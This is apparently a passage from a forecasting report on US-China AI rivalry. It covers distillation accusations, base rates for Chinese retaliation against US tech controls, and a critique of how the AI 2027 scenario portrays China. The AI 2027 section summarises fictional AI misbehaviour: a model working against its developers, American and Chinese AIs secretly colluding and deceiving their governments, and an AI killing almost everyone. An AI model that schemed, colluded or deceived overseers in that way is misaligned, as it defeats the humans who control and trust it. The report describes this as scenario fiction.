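The timing doesn't fit very well either. According to SCSP, which uses Epoch AI's index, the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. So most of the catching up came before the campaigns the agencies describe, which they date from "at least late 2024". This is only moderate evidence, because earlier copying may have gone unnoticed and the gap might have widened further without the later copying.

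The claim is more plausible for coding agents in 2026. Agentic coding skills depend heavily on later training, the labs reportedly asked Claude about them, and the campaigns against Claude were largest in this area. MiniMax and Alibaba may well owe a substantial part of their progress in it to American models.

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China reached a slightly softer conclusion, that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities. Their seven-month investigation included classified briefings and documents from American companies that use Chinese models. But the committees also drew on the September advisory, so their conclusion is only partly independent of it.

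Distillation probably saves Chinese labs a few months on particular skills, but it is unlikely to be the main reason they are competitive. This could be tested if American labs blocked most of the disguised access to their models for a time. If distillation is the main reason, Chinese models should fall behind in coding and tool use within about two release cycles. They should lose less ground in mathematics, where a model can learn from checkable answers.

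### Chinese denials

After the October sanctions, MOFCOM credited China's progress to the country's own long-term work on basic science and sustained investment, according to Xinhua. This claim has some merit, because Chinese labs have published methods that developers elsewhere now use. But a lab that does original research can also copy other developers' work.

State media attack the accusers' motives. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He also said that the whole industry uses distillation, which is true but doesn't address Anthropic's complaint about 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

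Moonshot could make a stronger denial by explaining why account data matched its senior employees' profiles, or by letting an outside auditor examine the data it used in later training. A company that offered such an audit would be more credible than one that relied on a ministry's statement.

### What "likely" awareness means

American intelligence analysts use "likely" to mean a probability of roughly 55% to 80%. The agencies apply the word to the Chinese government's awareness, which is a weak form of involvement. A government that knows about a practice may ignore it, protect the companies that do it, pay for it, or order it, and each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before.

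The Chinese government probably knew about the alleged copying after February 2026, when Anthropic published its accusations and Chinese newspapers reported them. Evidence that it already knew in late 2024 would be more informative about its role. The CAC's reported inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot suggests that at least one regulator didn't know exactly what the companies were doing, or didn't approve.

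The public evidence best supports the view that Beijing tolerates Chinese companies' copying of American models. It defends the companies abroad and isn't publicly known to have punished any of them for the copying. The companies had ample commercial reasons to copy the models without being ordered to. A ministry document that set distillation targets, or state funding for the intermediaries, would be evidence that Beijing directed the copying.

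### Grading an accusation

Five questions help to decide how much weight an accusation deserves:

1. **Source.** Did the accuser see the events, or is it repeating someone else? SCSP's total consists of Anthropic's figures, so the two count as one source.
2. **Interest.** What does the accuser gain if people believe it? An interest is a reason to ask for more detail, not to dismiss the claim.
3. **Technical trace.** Are there files, account records or dates that link the act to the accused, and could an outsider check any of them? Release dates are public, which is how the problem with R1 came to light.
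4. **Court test.** Has the accused had a chance to challenge the evidence before a judge? Sanctions and advisories don't provide one.
5. **State role.** Does the evidence show an order, help, knowledge, or only a failure to stop it?

The probabilities below are rough judgements on the public evidence:

| Accusation | Best evidence | Main weakness | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding stole Google's trade secrets | Copied files, and convictions that the judge upheld | Appeal pending | 98% |
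| MiniMax trained on Claude's outputs | Account data, and its switch to a new model within a day | No outside check | 95% |
| Without distillation, the best Chinese models would trail by at least three more months | The labs' effort to get data, and studies of later training | Nobody has compared models trained with and without it | 55% |
| Beijing directed the distillation campaigns | The agencies' judgement that it was "likely" aware | Awareness isn't direction | 10% |

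Forecasters need these grades mainly to estimate China's capabilities. The grades are a poor guide to American policy, because American officials act on much less evidence than a court requires. The State Department imposed its sanctions two months after a judge had thrown out the espionage convictions. An accusation with a low grade can still lead to an American measure, and Beijing will respond to that measure whether or not the accusation was true.

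## Forecasting the next response from past ones

Beijing protests against nearly every American technology measure, usually within days, but it restricts goods, companies, money or people in response to only about a third of them. That share is the base rate for a material response, meaning how often one occurred in comparable past cases.

### Twelve American measures and the replies

The table covers new American restrictions on Chinese technology that were at least 90 days old by early December 2026. A Chinese measure counts as a reply if officials tied it to an American restriction, or if it came soon after one and singled out the United States.

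| American measure | Beijing's reply within 90 days | Material? | Lag in days | Later suspended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Oct 2022: first controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools | Protests, then a complaint to the World Trade Organization | No | 66 (complaint) | – |
| 9 Aug 2023: limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chips | Protest | No | 1 | – |
| 17 Oct 2023: chip rule rewritten around TPP | Protest; export licences for graphite, with no stated link | Doubtful, counted as no | 3 (graphite) | No |
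| 2 Dec 2024: controls on memory and more tools | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | Yes | 1 | Yes, except for military users |
| 7 Jan 2025: Pentagon lists CXMT and others as military companies | Protest | No | Days | – |
| 13 Jan 2025: worldwide chip licensing system | Protest | No | 0 | – |
| 15 Apr 2025: licences required for Nvidia's H20 | Protest | No | Days | – |
| 13 May 2025: warning against using Huawei's AI chips anywhere | Threat of legal action against anyone who complied | No | 8 | – |
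| 29 Sept 2025: restrictions extended to companies half-owned by blacklisted ones (the affiliates rule) | Rare earth controls | Yes | 10 | Yes |
| May 2026: chip rules tightened for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Protest on 4 June | No | Days | – |
| 8 June 2026: Pentagon lists Alibaba, Baidu and others | Export ban on ten companies, procurement ban on 46 | Yes | 14 | None known |
| Mid-2026: limits on Chinese equipment by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Drone controls and other measures on 5 August | Yes | Unclear | None known |

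The table leaves out tariffs, routine additions to BIS's blacklist, and the June 2026 order on two AI models, which wasn't aimed at China in particular. Most of the blacklist additions drew only protests, but on 13 September 2025, a day after one of them, MOFCOM opened its inquiry into American analog chips.

Graphite is the hardest case to classify. MOFCOM announced export licences for it in October 2023, three days after the American chip rule, so commentators often call them retaliation. But the licences applied to buyers everywhere and replaced temporary controls from 2006. The European Union had also opened an inquiry into Chinese electric cars that month, and European carmakers need Chinese graphite.

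The subsidiary rule of May 2026 is easier to overlook because it drew only a protest, which Global Times reported. Cases like this get a day of coverage, while a mineral ban gets weeks, so an estimate from memory of how often China does more than protest will be too high.

Beijing's material replies have come quickly. The three with clear dates came after 1, 10 and 14 days. The August 2026 package responded to a series of FCC decisions that, according to China Daily, dated back to the leaders' meeting of October 2025, so its lag can't be measured from a single date. Beijing answered most of those decisions only with statements at the time, and counting each decision separately would further lower the base rate of material replies.

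### What timing can't show

A Chinese measure that follows an American one may have a different cause. From January to April 2025, Beijing took material action against American companies or goods every month, mostly over tariffs and Taiwan. A count based only on dates would therefore treat a prediction of retaliation as correct for both American measures of January 2025. It would do the same for the subsidiary rule because Beijing acted in June and August, but MOFCOM tied those actions to the Pentagon's list and the FCC.

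Even when China is responding to an American measure, it may have prepared the response beforehand. The rare earth package of October 2025 had several parts, including a detailed rule on foreign-made goods, and officials could hardly have drafted it all in the ten days after the American affiliates rule. They probably had the package ready and used the affiliates rule as the occasion to release it. If so, the American rule explains the package's timing but not its contents.

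American measures can also be responses to Chinese ones. In May 2025 the United States cut off sales of chip-design software to China, partly because Chinese rare earths were arriving too slowly. It allowed sales again in July after a deal. The table doesn't count the cutoff as a new American measure because it was a response to Chinese retaliation.

The 90-day limit misses slow responses. The CAC opened a security review of the American memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023, 175 days after the first chip controls in October 2022, and that May it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. Many analysts regard this as Beijing's real response to those controls. A one-year limit would include it, but would also pick up many more unrelated actions.

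### From a count to a probability

A simple rule turns the count into a starting forecast. With k material replies in n cases:

probability of a material reply = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary reply and one imaginary case without a reply. This stops a short run of identical cases from producing a forecast of 0% or 100%. Four replies in twelve cases give 5 ÷ 14, or 36%. A forecaster who counted graphite as a reply and forgot four of the protests would have five replies in eight cases, which give 6 ÷ 10, or 60%.

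If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, the twelve cases imply a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 17% and 57%. Even this wide range is too narrow, because the cases aren't independent. Five of the twelve American measures date from 2025, when a single trade war affected both governments' decisions.

The forecast also depends on which past measures are counted. BIS issued eight of the twelve, and only two of those eight drew a material reply, which gives a forecast of 30%. Counting from December 2024 gives four in nine and a forecast of 45%. The later period is probably the better guide to what Beijing is able to do, since China's regulations on dual-use exports took effect on 1 December 2024, two days before MOFCOM used them for the mineral ban. If the two American measures of 19 October 2026 (the DeepSeek order and the trade-secret sanctions) have drawn only protests by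 17 January, the full count will be four in 14 and the forecast 31%.

Four features of a new case justify moving away from these figures.

**Summits.** A coming summit doesn't reliably restrain Beijing. It announced its harshest package of measures three weeks before Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, when it wanted Washington to withdraw something. In 2026 it had a truce to protect, and it responded with narrow measures or statements. A forecast should therefore consider whether Beijing is going into a meeting to win a concession or to keep one it already has.

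When Beijing has suspended a measure until a set date, it can retaliate by letting the suspension expire. Material action is therefore more likely around such dates than in an ordinary week.

Beijing often responds to an American legal measure with one of the same kind. It imposed its own export controls in response to American ones and created company lists in response to an American list. A forecast of the type of response should start from the closest Chinese equivalent to the American measure.

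China is less likely to choose responses that would do more damage at home. Requiring licences for mineral exports costs it little in lost exports, but a ban on buying American chips would slow Chinese labs, and a raid on a large American employer would frighten other investors.

There are too few cases of any of these to support a precise correction. An adjustment that more than doubles the starting figure, or cuts it by more than half, should rest on specific evidence, such as a published draft or a date set in law.

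### The truce and the summits

Beijing can also respond by bargaining, and since late 2025 it has done so more often than it has retaliated. Trump and Xi have met four times in about a year:

| Meeting | Main result for technology and trade |
|---|---|
| Busan, 30 October 2025 | Both sides suspended their newest controls |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Small further steps, with the main chip controls intact |
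| Washington, 24 September 2026 | Longer truce, tariff cuts, AI dialogue and incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | No new deal on chips or rare earths |

In Busan, Washington agreed to cut tariffs by ten percentage points and to suspend the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025, according to the White House fact sheet in Tracking People's Daily's *US Factsheet Outlines China's Pledges*. China suspended the mineral ban and its October rare earth package. The package was then three weeks old, and the affiliates rule was a month old. The Star's *Trump-Xi 'amazing' summit brings tactical truce, not major reset* (2025) reported that Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security described the talks as an exchange of measures the two sides had imposed since Trump returned to office.

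Later meetings changed less. By the May 2026 summit, Washington had eased controls on the H200 and on mid-range chips and equipment but kept strict ones on the best chips and lithography machines, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The law firm Fredrikson noted that the new boards for trade and investment left existing export controls largely intact. In September, the leaders endorsed tariff cuts covering $30 billion of trade and extended the truce.

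Accounts of the Shenzhen summit disagree. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports agreement on AI guardrails and on maintaining the truce. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports nothing new on tariffs, rare earths or technology. The second account is safer for a forecaster to use, because MOFCOM's actions since the summit fit a truce that both sides still have to renew.

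### Government talks on AI

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The current talks began with a narrower problem, AI incidents that threaten national security. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice-Premier He Lifeng that the two governments notify each other of such incidents. Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

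Beijing accepted within a week. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) announced a channel for reporting incidents and an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that the White House announced both under the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI.

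The talks have produced few public results so far. Bessent said in early November that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but neither government appears to have published an account of a November round. After Shenzhen, he added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That commitment is broader than the promise about nuclear weapons and harder to check.

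An incident channel also works only if officials are willing to use it, and a government that reports a dangerous failure in one of its own systems reveals a weakness to a rival. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see the best prospects in shared problems such as cybersecurity. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency. Forecasters should therefore predict whether there will be a documented test or message on the channel, since both governments have already announced that it will exist.

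The AI talks can't give Beijing relief from chip controls while those controls are off the agenda. Beijing still benefits from the talks, because they help keep relations calm and China takes part as an equal on AI. It could suspend them in protest at almost no economic cost. It suspended climate and military talks in August 2022 and nuclear talks in July 2024, both times over Taiwan, but it did not suspend talks over any of the twelve technology measures.

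### Does retaliation deter Washington?

Analysts who think retaliation works point to Busan. In Brookings' *What happened when Trump met Xi*, Kyle Chan concluded that Beijing had learned it "pays to push back". Geopolitechs' *Trump-Xi meeting (analysis, transcripts, readouts, statements)* compares the result to nuclear deterrence, in which each side can hurt the other so badly that both hold back. On this view, every Chinese reply that hurts the United States makes the next American restriction less likely.

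The record since Busan supports a weaker version of this claim, because deterrence seems to have worked only against the broadest American measure. Washington has kept the affiliates rule suspended, but during the truce it also tightened the subsidiary rule, expanded the Pentagon's list, limited Chinese equipment, sanctioned five Chinese entities and issued the remote-access rule.

A table of American measures also can't show the full effect of deterrence. It omits plans that officials dropped because they feared a mineral ban, and officials may also choose measures they expect Beijing to tolerate. The 36% base rate therefore applies only to measures Washington decided to risk. The rate for a measure as broad as the affiliates rule should be much higher, perhaps 85%.

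The opposing view is that retaliation speeds up economic separation. Chinese mineral controls gave Washington a reason to pay for supplies from outside China, and China Money Network links the US government's investments in MP Materials and USA Rare Earth to a search for self-sufficiency. American chip controls have likewise pushed China to seek self-sufficiency.

These views mostly describe different periods, since shortages hurt within weeks but rival supplies take years to build. Retaliation can therefore deter Washington in 2027 and still leave Beijing with less leverage in 2035. Beijing can slow that loss by threatening more often than it acts, and by restricting exports narrowly enough that foreign buyers don't all look for new suppliers. Asia Society Policy Institute's *Trump and Xi Meet in Busan* suggested that a truce would give China time to build the bureaucracy for such controls.

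The next expiry of the truce will test whether fear of Chinese controls is the main reason Washington keeps the affiliates rule suspended. If Washington keeps it suspended even after American companies have secured other supplies of magnets, that fear can't be the main reason. If it lets the rule return as soon as those supplies arrive, the controls did deter Washington, but only temporarily.

### The remote-access rule

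On 17 November 2026, the day after the US remote-access rule, MOFCOM promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", as quoted in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It cited no law, set no date and said it hoped for consultation. The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and also promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

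The condition in MOFCOM's statement matters more than the tone. Washington will very probably keep the rule in some form, so Beijing should eventually act if it follows that statement. But MOFCOM set a similar condition when it responded to the trade-secret sanctions in October, and Beijing had taken no countermeasure by early December even though Washington left those sanctions in place.

The events since then suggest restraint:

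- On 18 November Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, a rare gesture, and the next day he called for both sides to stop disagreements from escalating.
- On 24 November MOFCOM extended the suspension of its mineral ban by two months. Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit*, had pointed out a week earlier that Beijing could restore the ban simply by letting the suspension lapse.
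- On 1 December MOFCOM protested against an American advisory about doing business in China. It complained about export controls in general but announced no measure, in the account of Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026).

The extension is the most informative of these, because Beijing could have retaliated with no effort and an easy excuse. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry's own institute, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times. But the previous suspension ran for a year, while this one ends on 27 January 2027, 17 days after the truce does. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that analysts connect the two dates. Beijing has kept the option of threatening to reinstate the ban during the January talks.

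In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, offers a reason for Beijing's restraint. She says officials there blame the latest American restrictions on divisions within the Trump administration, so they want to preserve Xi's relationship with Trump and work through friendly officials before the G20 summit in Miami in December. Retaliation could push Trump towards the officials who wanted the rule. Beijing's actions fit this explanation, but they would also make sense if Beijing were waiting to see how BIS handles licences.

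#### Updating the base rate

By 5 December, 19 days had passed without a material reply. The lag data make that silence meaningful. None of the three dated replies took longer than 14 days, so Laplace's rule puts the chance that a reply comes after day 19, if one comes at all, at (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 20%. The update then has three steps:

1. The chance of a reply that comes late is 36% × 20%, or about 7%.
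2. The chance of no reply within 90 days is 64%.
3. Silence so far rules out everything else, so the chance of a reply is now 7 ÷ (7 + 64), or about 10%.

Starting from the 45% rate since December 2024 gives 14% instead. The true figure is probably slightly higher than either, because this case has more reasons for delay than the earlier ones. The truce and the mineral suspension both expire before the 90 days end on 14 February. Data centre operators that already exceed the limit have until 17 February to get licences, which means much of the harm to Chinese companies hasn't happened yet. The warm summit and the extension of the mineral suspension are reasons not to adjust the forecast up by much. These considerations support a forecast of about 15%.

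| Event by 14 February 2027 | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| China takes any new material measure that officials tie to the rule | 15% | Base rate, lowered by the silence and raised by the January deadlines |
| It restricts named American companies over the rule | 7% | Beijing's usual narrow reply in 2026 |
| It opens an inquiry into an American chip or cloud company over the rule | 6% | Easy to start and easy to trade away |
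| The mineral ban or October 2025 rare earth rules return for any reason | 10% | Both suspensions need renewal in January |
| Credible reports say MOFCOM slowed magnet licences because of the rule | 15% | Beijing can deny it |
| Credible reports say Beijing approved more H200 imports | 30% | Labs may need to replace rented chips |
| Beijing suspends the AI dialogue over the rule | 3% | No precedent in a technology dispute |
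| Washington delays, suspends or softens the rule | 15% | It did so with the affiliates rule |

The events overlap, so the probabilities don't add up to 100%. China is still most likely to respond with more protest combined with bargaining. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Ganglani that the two governments might negotiate right up to the January deadline, so silence in December would be weak evidence that the talks have failed.

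If the truce is extended beyond 10 January and the remote-access rule stays in place, the 15% forecast should fall by roughly half. Another large American restriction before that date should raise it to perhaps 35%, since Beijing could then respond to both restrictions at once. The forecast should also rise if BIS rejects licences for data centres that serve ByteDance or Alibaba, although the 90 days will probably have ended by then, in which case the question will need a later deadline.

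## Checking how published scenarios portray China

Some of the most widely read forecasts of China's behaviour are scenarios, which are dated stories of how AI and politics might develop. Vice President JD Vance has read the best-known one, AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Critics complain that such stories portray China as a follower that only copies or steals American systems and has no strategy of its own. The complaint is partly fair to AI 2027, which gives Beijing few responses besides theft, talk of attacking Taiwan, and treaty offers that Washington ignores. However, the scenario was nearly right about China's computing power in 2026 and how far Chinese models would trail.

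### Five questions to ask of a scenario

1. **Does China have its own aims?** Look for a decision in which Beijing gives up some AI progress for something it values more. The real government did this when it held back purchases of Nvidia chips.
2. **Does more than one body decide?** Somebody in China should lose an argument, and at least one company should want something the state doesn't.
3. **Which tools does China use?** There are six to look for: substitution (home-made chips and leaner models), controls on information and researchers, controls on technology exports, pressure on supply chains, espionage, and bargaining.
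4. **Are the delays plausible?** MOFCOM has answered American measures within two weeks, a new order for AI chips takes about eight months to fill, and the AI Plus policy took 17 months to go from announcement to full document.
5. **Do China's moves change what America does?** One way to find out is to delete them from the story and see whether the American characters would still make the same choices.

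A good scenario can leave out a tool. The omission becomes a fault when the tool would probably have changed the plot.

### China's part in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his non-profit, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario in April 2025. These are the main events that involve China:

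- **Mid-2026:** China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is six months behind. China's leader, the General Secretary, "wakes up" and starts to nationalise AI research. Companies begin to share their methods, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. More than 80% of new chips go to a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Some Party members discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan.
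- **February 2027:** China steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. Washington retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.
- **August 2027:** DeepCent is two months behind but advances at only half OpenBrain's speed. The White House tightens chip controls. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, and China's approaches about an arms control treaty lead nowhere.
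- **September 2027:** OpenBrain's staff find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, and they describe the evidence in an internal memo.
- **October 2027:** The memo leaks to the press. A new committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and the President rejects a Chinese offer of major concessions in return for a pause. The American and Chinese AIs later make a secret deal with each other, which their governments mistake for a peace treaty, and in 2030 the AI they designed together kills almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and builds an AI that obeys it. China's AI secretly betrays its own government to the American one, and a bloodless coup leads to elections in China.

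A summary by the AI Futures Project gives the zone 10% of the world's AI compute, about as much as a single top American lab. But in the full text, 10% is China's entire share in August 2027, and the zone has only a little more than half of that share. In February 2027, the zone has the equivalent of 2 million H100s and draws two gigawatts of power.

### How AI 2027 does on the checklist

At the start of the scenario, China has its own aims. The General Secretary has long preferred factories to software, and he distrusts software companies. Once he changes his mind, he rarely sacrifices progress in the AI race for growth, jobs or independence from foreign chips. In late 2027, he wants a pause, both because AI could let Washington overthrow his government and because Chinese safety researchers have frightened him. This portrayal is hardly a caricature, since he takes uncontrolled AI more seriously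 than the American president does.

The scenario is weaker on who makes decisions in China. It includes hawks, doves and spies, but it doesn't show a ministry with its own powers or Huawei profiting from the chip shortage. The other labs join DeepCent's collective without a visible fight. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention in a footnote that some companies don't want to give all their computing power to the national effort, and this is the closest the story comes to a conflict between business and the state.

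Three of the six tools get serious treatment: substitution, espionage and bargaining. Espionage gets the most attention. For substitution, China doubles its computing power in the year to mid-2026, to the equivalent of 3 million H100s, with more than half of the increase coming from Huawei. China's bargaining offers fail. Information controls are mostly covered in a supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which expects China to stay fairly open until it has nearly caught up, because until then it gains more by learning from others than by keeping secrets. After the theft, China separates its researchers into closed groups and watches them. Export controls on technology and pressure on supply chains are absent from the plot.

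Some of the scenario's delays are carefully thought out. The zone has electricity for a giant cluster at least a year before it has the chips to fill it, and merging the labs takes about a year. A one-year merger is fast for China, where a policy document can take longer, but it is possible if the top leader insists.

AI 2027 also portrays the theft better than critics allow. China's spies think they may get only one chance, so the leadership has to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model while OpenBrain improves its security. The stolen model doesn't remove China's compute deficit, and DeepCent soon falls behind again. Some readers asked why China doesn't steal the next model too. One reviewer of the drafts answered that OpenBrain is by then much harder to steal from, and that China is so close behind that another theft would gain it little.

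In the scenario, China strongly affects what Americans do, but only through how close behind it is and what it steals. The White House would have less reason to put military and intelligence staff into OpenBrain's security team without the theft, and the committee would have less reason to keep using Agent-4 without a rival two months behind. Removing China's diplomacy would change almost nothing, because Americans never react to anything China offers or withholds.

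#### The arithmetic of centralisation

DeepCent keeps up mainly because China concentrates its chips in one national effort. In Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), China's share of the world's AI compute stays at about 13%, but the portion China devotes to AGI rises to 90%. The national effort therefore has about 12% of the world's AI compute (13% × 90%) by the end of 2027.

The starting point is less clear. Dean writes that China devoted 40% of its compute to AGI before centralisation, which would be about 5% of the world total, yet he gives that share as 2% and elsewhere estimates 3%. Centralisation therefore multiplies China's effort by between two and six. Depending on the multiple, the zone would be anything from a useful reform to the most important Chinese decision in the story.

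### AI 2027's China of 2026, compared with events

| In the scenario | By early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China has 12% of world AI compute | About 10% | Close |
| Chips in China equal 3 million H100s by mid-2026 | About 2.8 million by the end of 2026, on this report's middle estimate | Close, but later |
| The best Chinese lab trails by six months | Six to nine months | Close |
| Chinese chips trail by three years | About four years | Close |
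| Huawei makes 2 million AI chips in the year to mid-2026 | About 1.2 million | Too high |
| China legally imports about a million weaker chips in that year | Very few | Wrong |
| The state begins to nationalise AI research | AGI is an approved goal, but the labs still compete | Wrong so far |
| One zone receives over 80% of new chips | No known site comes close | Wrong so far |
| Leaders discuss attacking Taiwan over chips | No public evidence | Can't be judged |
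| Spies prepare to steal a frontier model | No public evidence | Can't be judged |

The estimated totals were more accurate than the figures used to calculate them. AI 2027 overestimated the number of Huawei chips but assumed less computing power per chip than Epoch AI does, so the two errors partly cancelled out. Europe 2031 also judged the AI Futures Project's estimate of China's share of computing power in 2026 (11%) to be plausible, though it measured the share in electricity.

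The scenario was wrong about politics. *Red Lines* (2026) counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models in June, all of which release their weights. In October, Epoch AI could still compare the revenues of six leading Chinese AI companies, which together earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies in a national collective would have little need for separate customers. Investors weren't behaving as if a national AGI project was coming either. According to Caixin Global's *Year in Review* (2026), Chinese investment shifted in 2025 from general models to applications for particular industries.

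By February 2027 the fictional zone should have about 25 times the computing power of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. China would need to move a huge number of existing chips there, because factories couldn't make enough new ones in time.

The awakening could still come late. AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If everything in the scenario slipped at that rate from April 2025, China would wake up around March 2027 and steal the weights in early 2028. A fair forecaster would wait until those dates before calling either prediction a failure. But a delay can't explain the events of 2026 that don't appear anywhere in the scenario.

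The most important difference between AI 2027 and actual events is that Beijing turned down chips. The scenario assumes that Washington limits chip imports and China takes them whenever it can, but in 2026 Washington licensed exports of Nvidia's H200 and Beijing held back imports. The scenario also includes no Chinese controls on mineral exports, though China's commerce ministry had banned gallium exports to the United States four months before AI 2027 came out.

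China reportedly restricted AI researchers' travel while its labs were still well behind, whereas Dean expected an information lockdown only after they had nearly caught up. DGA Group's *AI Decrypted* (January 2026) already described China's scrutiny of the Manus sale as part of a growing constraint on moving AI talent and know-how abroad. A government that fears losing its researchers has a reason to restrict their travel long before they lead the world.

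The two governments also negotiated far more than they do in AI 2027, with four summits and an AI dialogue in about a year. In the scenario, diplomacy becomes serious only when superintelligence is close.

### The critics and the authors' replies

AI Futures Project published *Why America Wins* in reply to the many readers who thought its scenario underestimated China. The reply focuses on compute. It estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, and that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. It then assumes, in China's favour, that China puts two-thirds of its compute into one project while American compute stays scattered. Even so, the leading American company has 15% to 20% of world compute, compared with 10% for the Chinese project.

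One critic wrote in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* that the compute forecast "basically completely ignores China" as a producer of chips. That is too strong, because the forecast includes Huawei's output and smuggled chips. But it models production in detail only for TSMC and its suppliers, so a reader can't see what would have to happen for Chinese factories to do better. The AI Futures Project replied that Huawei's system needs about twice as much silicon and memory as Nvidia's for the same performance.

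The reply about talent is less convincing. The authors estimate that a thousand times more research talent would speed up progress only 25 times, because researchers would lack the compute to test their ideas. On that scale, they argue, a Chinese advantage of two to four times "barely even registers". Suppose that speed rises as a fixed power of talent:

1. If 1,000^a = 25, then a = log 25 ÷ log 1,000, or about 0.47.
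2. Four times the talent then gives 4^0.47, or about 1.9 times the speed.

Nearly doubling the speed of research would matter a lot in a race where the gap is a few months. The paper's better argument is that China may not have such an advantage, since American labs recruit worldwide, including from China.

AI 2027 also concedes that China will be in a strong position if AI starts to improve itself rapidly only in the 2030s, because by then China may make advanced chips in large numbers. It claims only that China can't escape its chip shortage by 2027, and the evidence on Huawei's production supports that.

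But this answers only one of the two complaints. A compute deficit limits China's choices and explains why it trails, but it doesn't explain why China would neglect the things it leads in, such as magnets and refined minerals. If anything, a weaker position in chips gives Beijing more reason to use those strengths.

The other common defence is that a scenario has to simplify. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted to be concrete even though that meant describing one of many possible futures. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* website also invites people to write alternatives and offers thousands of dollars in prizes. The need to simplify is a good reason to leave out the names of ministries, but a poor reason to leave out supply-chain pressure, which has already made an American president trade away a restriction on Chinese companies.

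The word "follower" can also describe either a country's AI research or its government's strategy. Some prominent people in Chinese AI accept that their labs follow in research. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), one speaker argued that Chinese teams can do better with few chips once a new approach exists, but that leading a new paradigm may be the core problem China still has to solve. He blamed a shortage of people willing to take risks. A scenario in which DeepCent copies OpenBrain's methods is therefore defensible, but a government whose labs follow in research can still have its own strategy.

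### What Chinese readers made of it

Researchers looked for Chinese-language coverage in the days after AI 2027 appeared, mostly between 4 and 7 April 2025, and analysed nine items: a news article, a forum thread, two videos and five blog or social media posts. Four left out the US-China rivalry almost entirely, one mentioned it only briefly, and four discussed it openly.

The news article on Sina Finance and The Paper ran a timeline that left out all the events in China. A blogger on Tencent News kept one line about China fully awakening in mid-2026 and joked that the country had woken up early. The most faithful short retelling included the theft and Taiwan, but its author called it science fiction.

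Readers on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, were more direct. Many objected to China's role as the antagonist, and one asked why former OpenAI staff hated China when so many of OpenAI's employees were Chinese immigrants. Others suspected that the authors wanted to influence American policy. That suspicion has some basis, since *Why America Wins* urges Washington to enforce chip controls, although its authors would prefer a US-China agreement to a race.

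The researchers suggested that censorship might show how seriously Beijing takes AGI. People in China could open the AI 2027 website without special software, even though the Communist Party loses power in one of the scenario's endings. The researchers argued that if officials considered the race to AGI a matter of national security, they would block such forecasts more consistently and promote an official view.

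This indicator is clever but weak. Censors pay most attention to material that could mobilise a large audience, and most of these items reached very few people. The Zhihu thread had about 155,000 views, but one of the videos had 105 and one post had 24. Writers may also have cut the sensitive parts themselves. Several items repeated the same mistake about the report's length, which suggests they copied from one another, so the nine items provide less evidence than nine independent reactions would. They show how some Chinese writers handled a delicate subject in one week of 2025, but they reveal almost nothing about what officials thought.

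### Other scenarios

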